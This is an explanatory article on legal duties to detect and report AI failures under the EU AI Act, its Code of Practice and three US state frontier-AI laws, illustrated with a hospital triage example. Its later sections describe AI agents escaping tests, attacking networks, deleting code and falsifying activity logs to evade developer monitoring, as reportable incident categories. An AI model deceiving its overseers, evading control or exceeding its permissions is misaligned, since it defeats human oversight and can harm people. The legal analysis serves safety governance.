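# Preventive safety obligations for AI systems: legal duties to detect failures and reduce risk

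## What preventive safety duties are and what failures they address

Preventive safety obligations are legal duties to find the ways an AI system could fail and reduce those risks before anyone is harmed. They also include duties to monitor the system once it is in use, and to report and correct failures. An AI system here means software that works out from its input what to produce, such as a prediction or a hiring recommendation. Lawyers call these duties *ex ante* ("from before") because they apply whether or not harm follows, so a company that skips a required test has broken the law even if its product never hurts anyone.

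Liability, by contrast, is an *ex post* obligation to pay compensation after harm has occurred. Car owners are subject to both kinds of law. In many countries they must have their cars inspected periodically, and an inspector can fail a car for worn brakes that have never caused a crash. If the car does hit someone, an insurer or a court decides who pays. Compensation doesn't repair the brakes on other cars, but the prospect of paying it gives every owner a reason to maintain their own.

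A preventive law has to set out in advance who looks for problems in an AI system, when they look, and what they must do if they find one. Inspectors also need to know beforehand what to check, whereas a court can examine what went wrong after the harm has happened. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, a chapter on regulating AI models with many uses, Coglianese and Crum (2025) count this as an advantage of liability, because no official has to predict whether the damage will come from bad training data, the design of the algorithm or faulty hardware.

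### The chain of duties

Most preventive laws for AI follow roughly the same sequence: identify the risks, reduce them, test the system, keep logs, monitor the system in use, detect failures, report them, and correct them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers the whole sequence. Its most extensive duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring or as a safety component of a regulated product. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. Public authorities supervise both.

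Article 9 of the AI Act (reproduced in full on the AI Act Explorer website) requires the provider to run a documented process called a risk management system. The provider must analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them in a fixed order of preference, first designing out risks where technically feasible, then adding controls for those it cannot remove, and finally giving deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training to handle the rest. It must also test the AI system before release against measures and thresholds it has already defined. The process repeats for as long as the AI system exists, because data from real use must feed back into the risk analysis.

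Before release, the provider has to build the system to record events automatically throughout its life. Without these records, anyone investigating the system after release has little evidence to work with. This duty, like the others for high-risk systems, has been enacted but does not apply yet. The AI Act Explorer's *Article 12* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

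Safety duties continue after release, even if the provider has tested properly, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested. After release, the deployer has duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must use the system as instructed, put competent people in charge of overseeing it, monitor how it runs, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. The provider runs post-market monitoring, a planned collection and review of experience from use. The definition reproduced in the AI Act Explorer's *Chapter IX* gives the purpose of this monitoring as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

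A person or an automated system still has to recognise failures in the data that monitoring produces. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers do this in layers. Fast automated classifiers screen the system's inputs and outputs as it runs. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the first layer flagged, and periodic reviews of the accumulated logs look for patterns that both layers miss. People, rather than automated monitors, still reported 38.3% of the incidents in one analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites.

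Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), an unofficial copy of the rule, puts the general deadline at 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or sooner if the provider has already established a probable causal link to the system. Providers must also repair, withdraw, disable or recall a system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page.

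### Four kinds of failure

Different duties catch different failures, the first of which is an error on unfamiliar input. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that builds a general-purpose model into its ordering system, where it reliably passes orders to the kitchen. The restaurant then lets the model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergens. Risk identification and testing are meant to catch this kind of error, but they can do so only for inputs that somebody thought to try. Testing how the model takes orders doesn't show how it will answer questions about allergens. In this example, the deployer's duty to follow the provider's instructions might have helped more than any test, because the deployer changed how the model was used.

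Drift is a change in the data or the setting after deployment that makes a system less accurate than it was when the provider tested it. Coglianese and Crum point out that models learn from past data, while conditions in the world keep changing. In medicine, a new diagnostic procedure can alter how doctors classify a disease, and a model that learned the old classification will keep using it. Testing before release could not have revealed the problem, because the model was still accurate then, and the software doesn't crash or display an error when drift occurs. Only post-market monitoring can catch drift, and only if someone compares the system's answers with what later turned out to be true.

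People can misuse an AI system even when it works exactly as its designers intended. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists among recent cases a $25.6 million financial scam that criminals carried out with the help of general-purpose AI. The law's first defence is to analyse foreseeable misuse, which should lead the provider to build in safeguards. The second is to screen inputs and outputs during use. Both are less effective when honest and dishonest uses look alike, as with a voice-cloning program that produces much the same audio for a film studio as for a fraudster.

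The last kind of failure involves agents, AI systems that take actions in other software, such as editing files or sending messages, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent can act beyond its permission. Wei and Heim's list includes an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which presumably nobody had authorised it to do. Deletion takes seconds, so an alarm raised afterwards is too late. Protection has to come from the risk-reduction step, through limits on which files the agent can reach or a requirement that a person approve anything irreversible. Investigators also need logs of each action and of any change in the agent's permissions, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not record enough.

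Real cases can fit more than one category. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into handing over control of an account. This involves both misuse by a person and an agent doing something it should not have had the power to do. They treat such categories as analytical aids that can overlap. A provider that plans for only one of them will leave part of the risk unaddressed.

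### Hazards, near misses and incidents

Before a company can report failures, it has to know which events count. Wei and Heim set out a sequence adapted from safety engineering, which can be illustrated with the restaurant example. The model's unreliable knowledge of allergens is a *hazard*, a condition in the system that could contribute to harm. Once customers can ask the model about their allergies, they are exposed to the hazard, which Wei and Heim call a *situation*. If the model tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and a waiter corrects it before the food arrives, that is a *near miss*, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If the customer eats the dish and falls ill, it is a *harm event*. A *serious incident* is a harm event that crosses a severity threshold, which in the EU AI Act means death, serious injury to health or one of a few other listed outcomes.

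Definitions differ on whether a near miss, such as the wrong answer about nuts in the waiter's case, counts as an incident. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and harm events, while noting that the field had reached no consensus by July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, uses a narrower definition. Its report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The report classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as hazards.

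The definition used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of documented AI harms, falls between these. It covers an alleged "harm or near harm event", but Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the outcome. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked as intended. The database classifies dangers that have not yet produced any event separately, as "issues". An early example was the finding that slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

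Sorting real events this way is harder than it looks from the definitions. In an older AI Incident Database coding exercise covering 100 incidents, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

Legal definitions mostly match the OECD's. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, as quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, so a near miss does not count. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable general-purpose models, defines a "critical safety incident", which also requires harm except when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

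Excluding near misses means losing useful information. The restaurant and the provider can learn everything from the waiter's correction that they would have learned from a poisoning, without anyone falling ill. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite researchers who want the law to require reports of every incident and near miss, but weigh this against the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports. The gap in EU law is narrower than the definition suggests, though, because Article 20 can apply before any harm occurs. A provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk must investigate the causes and inform the authority, and a serious enough near miss could trigger that duty.

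### Three styles of rule

At every link in the chain, lawmakers must still decide how much to dictate. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation*, which draws on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, distinguishes three approaches, which car brakes can again illustrate. A technology-based rule, which later writers often call prescriptive, specifies the measure, such as anti-lock brakes in every car. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as stopping within a certain distance from a certain speed, and lets the manufacturer choose the means. Management-based regulation requires the manufacturer to study how its brakes might fail, plan and document its own precautions, and carry them out.

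The AI Act mixes these approaches. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 12 prescribes the minimum contents of the log, including the start and end time of each use and the identity of the people who checked the result. Article 9 is largely management-based. It requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and the provider to test against thresholds, but it doesn't set a number for either.

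In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum think that general-purpose models leave regulators with few alternatives to management-based rules, under which the firm, which knows its product best, does the detailed work. A prescriptive rule would require officials to foresee uses that surprise even the developers, and to specify a training process so intricate that no one can produce exactly the same model twice. Performance standards suit a tool with a single measurable job, such as checking legal citations, but work poorly once someone gives the tool a second job. The paper compares management-based rules to a dog's leash, which allows movement but protects bystanders only while a person holds the handle firmly.

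Safety plans that firms write themselves are difficult to oversee. A firm can write a weak plan, and Coglianese and Crum's case for trusting firms with the task depends on the firms having the right incentives. An inspector can see whether a car has anti-lock brakes, but an official judging whether a company has thought hard enough about how its model might fail needs to understand the model nearly as well as the company does. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators to have ample resources and first-rate technical staff.

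## What the EU requires for high-risk AI systems

Suppose a company sells triage software to hospitals. The software reads each emergency patient's age, vital signs and symptoms, ranks the patient by urgency, and shows the ranking to a nurse, who can change it. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Some months after the hospital starts using the software, a nearby geriatric clinic closes. Many more frail, elderly patients now come to the emergency department, and the rankings become less accurate.

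The example is set in 2028 because the duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed them to December 2027 for the listed areas and August 2028 for regulated products.

Emergency triage is one of the listed areas. According to *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a review of the European Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm Osborne Clarke, a system that prioritises emergency patients is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. Tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls are not high-risk. Triage software that also gives clinical guidance about individual patients would probably be a medical device too, so both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law could apply. The company in this example sells triage software that doesn't give clinical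 guidance.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider sells it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that markets a system as suitable for almost any use cannot avoid the high-risk rules with a disclaimer in its terms of service. A hospital that used an ordinary chatbot for triage could itself take on the provider's duties.

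### Before the software reaches a hospital

A company that makes software for ranking hospital patients by urgency must complete its first round of risk management before it sells the software. The obvious danger is that the software ranks a seriously ill patient too low, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the company to work out when that could happen. For example, elderly people with serious infections often have no fever, so a model trained mostly on data from younger adults may rank them too low. The company must also consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. Article 10 requires the training and test data to reflect the setting in which hospitals will use the system.

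Suppose the company's tests show that the software recognises 95% of urgent cases among younger patients but only 75% among the frail elderly. If the elderly make up a tenth of urgent cases, the software recognises 93% overall. If their share rises to four tenths, the overall figure falls to 87%, even though the software hasn't changed. The company could have predicted this fall only if it had calculated the figure for each group separately.

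Article 9 sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so the company must judge whether the remaining danger, called the *residual risk*, is acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A regulator can dispute that judgement later. The company has to weigh one kind of error against another. If the triage software treats more borderline patients as urgent, it will miss fewer emergencies, but some people with sprained ankles will see a doctor before people who are sicker.

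A single numerical limit on failures would make little sense in a law that also covers hiring software and lifts. The EU uses its normal method for products, in which the law states the goal and technical standards supply the detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard, called a *harmonised standard*, is legally presumed to have met the requirement, though it may choose another method. Standards may not set a number either. ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. How many missed emergencies a hospital should tolerate is partly a moral question, so it is easier for a standards committee to prescribe a procedure for choosing the number than to choose it.

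The logs that Article 12 requires must help people spot risks, support the company's monitoring and let the hospital check how the software is running. The Act doesn't list what a triage log must contain, but a useful one would include the patient's data, the software's ranking, the nurse's final ranking and the model version. Without the nurse's ranking, nobody could later count how often nurses disagreed with the software.

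Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the software so that the nurses who use it can understand its limits, notice odd results, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The company can build in some measures, such as an override button, and specify others for the hospital to carry out, such as training. An override button does little good if a busy nurse has stopped checking the rankings, so the company should test the software with nurses as well as on old patient records.

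Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack throughout their life. A provider can therefore breach it when a system's performance drifts, even if nobody has been harmed. The Article requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the provider must state the figure in the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a system malfunctions if it fails to deliver the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. A provider whose system is 87% accurate would therefore have a better defence if it had stated 85% than if it had stated 93%, although the Commission also lists significant drops in accuracy among its examples of malfunctions.

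Article 17 requires the company to have a documented quality management system, with procedures for design, testing, data handling, monitoring, incident reports and contact with the authorities. The company must also set out which managers are responsible for what. It should therefore decide, before any patient is harmed, who will investigate a hospital's complaint and who will decide whether to report it. The European Union's Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies comply with parts of this article in a simplified way.

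Finally, the company assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. The Act does not require an outside assessor for simple triage software like this. The rules differ for medical devices. The lawyer Nils Lölfing told Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, that a device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve it, which in practice means roughly class IIa and above, the middle and upper risk classes. The device assessment then has to cover the AI Act's requirements too.

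### After the patients change

The hospital's duty to monitor begins once it starts using the software. Article 26 also requires the hospital to make sure the input data suit the system's purpose, but only for data it controls. For example, it controls how its nurses record a pulse. It doesn't control which patients arrive, but it knows that the geriatric clinic has closed, which the company may not know.

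Article 72 requires the company to monitor the system actively and systematically, so it cannot just wait for complaints. Its written monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation. A good plan for triage would compare each ranking with the diagnosis that doctors eventually made, separately for each age group. The company needs the hospital's records for this, but Article 72 mentions deployers only as a possible source of data, so the two organisations will probably have to agree by contract what the hospital shares and how often. The Act sets no schedule for these checks and doesn't specify how large a fall in accuracy should prompt action.

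Suppose the company compares the records every three months and discovers the fall to 87%. If the fall gives the company reason to think the software no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct or withdraw the product. If the hospital has reason to think the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the company and the authority and stop using the software.

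Under EU product law, a product presents a risk if its potential for harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable". A hospital manager therefore has to make much the same judgement that Article 9 left to the company, probably with less technical knowledge. Switching the software off has dangers too, because nurses who have relied on it for months would have to manage an unusually full department without it.

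### When a patient comes to harm

At the end of August 2028, an 80-year-old woman arrives with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The software ranks her as non-urgent and the nurse accepts the ranking. The woman waits four hours and ends up in intensive care. On Monday 4 September, doctors reviewing the case link the delay to the ranking.

The hospital and the company now have to decide whether this was a serious incident. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes, which lawyers call limbs:

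- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The woman's case belongs under (a), because the European Commission's draft guidance counts a longer stay in hospital as serious harm. The draft also narrows the other categories. Disruption is irreversible if, for example, a hospital loses patient records that it cannot reconstruct. Although (c) does not use the word "serious", the Commission would require reports only of significant, large-scale interference with people's rights, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count.

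The event counts only if the software caused the harm. Under the Commission's draft test, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The nurse's decision doesn't break the causal link. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The company could still argue that the woman would have needed intensive care even with prompt treatment, since some patients with sepsis do.

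The company might also blame the hospital, because the Commission's draft excludes harm that results from unexpected mistakes by users. If the instructions warned hospitals not to rely on the rankings for frail patients, the company could argue that the staff caused the delay by ignoring the warning. But the draft does cover foreseeable misuse, and the hospital would answer that this misuse was foreseeable because busy staff often miss such warnings.

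The causal link also affects the deadline. The provider must normally report at once when a link is probable, but for a death, it must report as soon as it suspects one, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. The provider can't put off the report by prolonging its investigation, because final deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

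| Type of serious incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure under (b), or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The hospital must inform the company immediately, which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then inform the authority. If the company learns of the case on 5 September, it has until 20 September to report it, or until 15 September if the woman has died. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. If the company doesn't answer the hospital within 24 hours, the hospital must take over the company's reporting duties.

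After reporting, the company must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates and overwriting the training data. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and the national authorities must immediately notify the Commission.

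Article 73 requires less reporting when other EU laws already impose similar duties. If the triage software were a medical device, the company would report the woman's injury under device law, and Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Software that consistently underrated the urgency of elderly patients' cases might count as such a breach, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination, but errors at one hospital may not be widespread enough to meet the Commission's test. A similar limit applies to providers that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission's draft discusses electricity, water and banking as examples.

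If the company had built its software on a general-purpose model that it also developed, the European Union's Omnibus would require it to report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. This rule does not apply to medical devices.

### Late standards and unfinished guidance

Providers must prepare for these duties without some of the technical detail they expected. In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in producing standards and establishing national authorities. They also told the Commission to request further standards to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law on their particular product at the same time. If harmonised standards are not available, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

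The guidance on incident reports is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It had still not published a final version according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the think tank Future of Privacy Forum updated after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also lists the guidance as a draft in an overview that includes the new dates. The 24-hour limit for hospitals and the test for causation could therefore change, and some of the draft's lists of examples are still blank.

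The Omnibus replaced a binding template for post-market monitoring with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to design a plan that suits their product, but leaves those in the listed areas only three months to use the guidance before their duties begin.

Some countries have not yet decided who will receive the reports. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their supervisory authorities, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of their contact points. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

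### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. It delayed them by 16 months for the listed areas and by a year for regulated products. The delay covers the rules on which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, which together include Articles 9 to 17 and Article 26.

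The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. It changed Article 72 only by replacing the template. It did not change the wording of Article 73, but it did redirect some reports to the AI Office. Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu gives for Article 73.

The duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents probably have no practical effect yet. Both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines also describe the "corresponding obligations" as postponed, with no exception for monitoring or incident reports. Those guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, a company that sells triage software in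 December 2026 has good reason to think it need not report a serious incident under the AI Act, though device law already applies if the software is a medical device.

Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates because, under the European Union's amended rules, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can continue selling that version to other hospitals for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include the software in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

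This exemption deals poorly with drift. When the geriatric clinic closes, the patients change but the software's design does not, so an exempt system stays exempt however inaccurate it becomes. Retraining the model to recognise sepsis in elderly patients could count as a significant change in design and make the company subject to the full set of duties, so a company that wants to avoid those duties would have a reason not to correct the error.

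## What the law requires of developers of the most capable models

Unlike a company that sells triage software to hospitals, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what it will be used for, because the same model can write code or explain chemistry. Lawmakers therefore could not sort these models by purpose and instead sorted them mainly by the amount of computing used in training, a rough indicator of capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

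The EU's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025 for new releases, and the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. California's law is in force as of December 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

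### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Article doesn't specify which tests are sufficient or how many days count as undue delay.

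Much of that detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. A company that signs the chapter must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For each model, it must then examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It compares the results with risk levels it set in its own framework, and may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

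Before release, the company must also send the AI Office a Model Report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model's characteristics and the steps the company took to assess and reduce systemic risk. The company can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report. The public may see less than the AI Office, because the Code only requires companies to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

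Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after release. Companies can collect feedback from users, open channels for anonymous reports and pay outsiders who find flaws. They must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the model. Monitoring a general-purpose model is harder than monitoring triage software, because a developer rarely learns what a user did with an answer about chemistry.

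Commitment 8 requires the company to decide who is responsible for all this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. For example, the head of a product team might own a risk and manage it day to day, while a risk officer helps manage it and monitors the work. A board committee might oversee them both, and auditors might provide assurance that the arrangement works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

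Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Measures 9.1 to 9.4 require companies to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and research papers, and to let users and other developers report them. A report to the authorities must include the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, any corrective action and a root-cause analysis. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the records for at least five years.

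The deadline for the first report depends on the type of incident. According to the law firm BCLP, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm. These deadlines come from the Code. A company that has not signed it only has to meet the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

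The AI Act's definition of "serious incident" was written for AI systems, so it is hard to apply when the duty falls on the provider of a model. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that "property" in the definition seems to mean physical objects, so a model could break into another company's servers without causing a serious incident. The Commission tries to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. It is also unclear whether the duty covers near misses, or whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, since the Act essentially applies to models on the EU market.

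The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the Code does not change a company's duties under Article 55. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show this another way. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can expect "increased trust". The Commission could fine a signatory that ignored the Code only if the company had also breached the Act.

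### Who the state laws cover and what they must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Computing used to fine-tune or otherwise modify an earlier model counts toward the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definitions, although New York exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

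Computing power is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. It said the law would miss, for example, the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which US government testers had found far more vulnerable than similar American models to *jailbreaking* (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). More efficient training could also produce riskier models below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

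Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in the *system card*, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model.

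Large developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. Illinois will require this plan from 1 January 2028, a year after its law takes effect. In all three states, companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy and security allow.

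Because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are normally due every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The Institute for Law & AI sees a weakness in the Californian rule, because a company that assesses its internal risks less thoroughly will have less to send.

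### The four limbs of a critical safety incident

All three state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term in nearly identical words. The definition relies on another term, *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

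- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft that would be a crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. The first covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a foreign government copied a company's weights, the company would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition unless it resulted in death or injury.

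The second limb is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", such as a terrorist attack that killed 60 people with a nerve agent a model had helped make. The Institute for Law & AI reads this as covering only harm above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A company following that reading would not report an attack that injured 20 people, but the text refers simply to "harm", and a regulator might interpret it more broadly.

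The third category is "loss of control" of a frontier model, which also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the three laws defines the term. An AI agent that escaped from a test and damaged another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, would fall outside this category if nobody was physically hurt.

The fourth category of reportable incident is the only one that does not require harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. For example, if an agent doing routine programming inside the company falsifies its activity log to hide that it has copied restricted files, the company must report this only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Institute for Law & AI doubts that a developer can make that judgement with confidence.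 Companies also do not have to report deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

California may broaden the definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments to the law, including a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents.

### How quickly companies must report

Suppose a company is testing an agent that is also on sale in the EU. The agent escapes from the test, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, and a patient dies. The company learns all this on 1 March 2028. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by 4 March. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. Under the Code's limit for cybersecurity breaches, the company would have until 6 March to inform the AI Office, or until 3 March if the attack also seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If other patients are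 in imminent danger, all three states require the company to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

If the hospital's staff had restarted the equipment before anyone was hurt, the company might not have had to report anything to the states, but it probably would still have had to tell the AI Office, because the Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

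The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't yet discovered one. New York and Illinois leave less room for that argument because their 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use | Maximum fine |
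|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches in the Commission's view | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Unclear | Unclear if the model is not on the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour alerts | Only deception under the fourth limb | Covered | $1 million per violation |
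| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour alerts | Only deception under the fourth limb | Covered | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for 24-hour alerts | Only deception under the fourth limb | Covered | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

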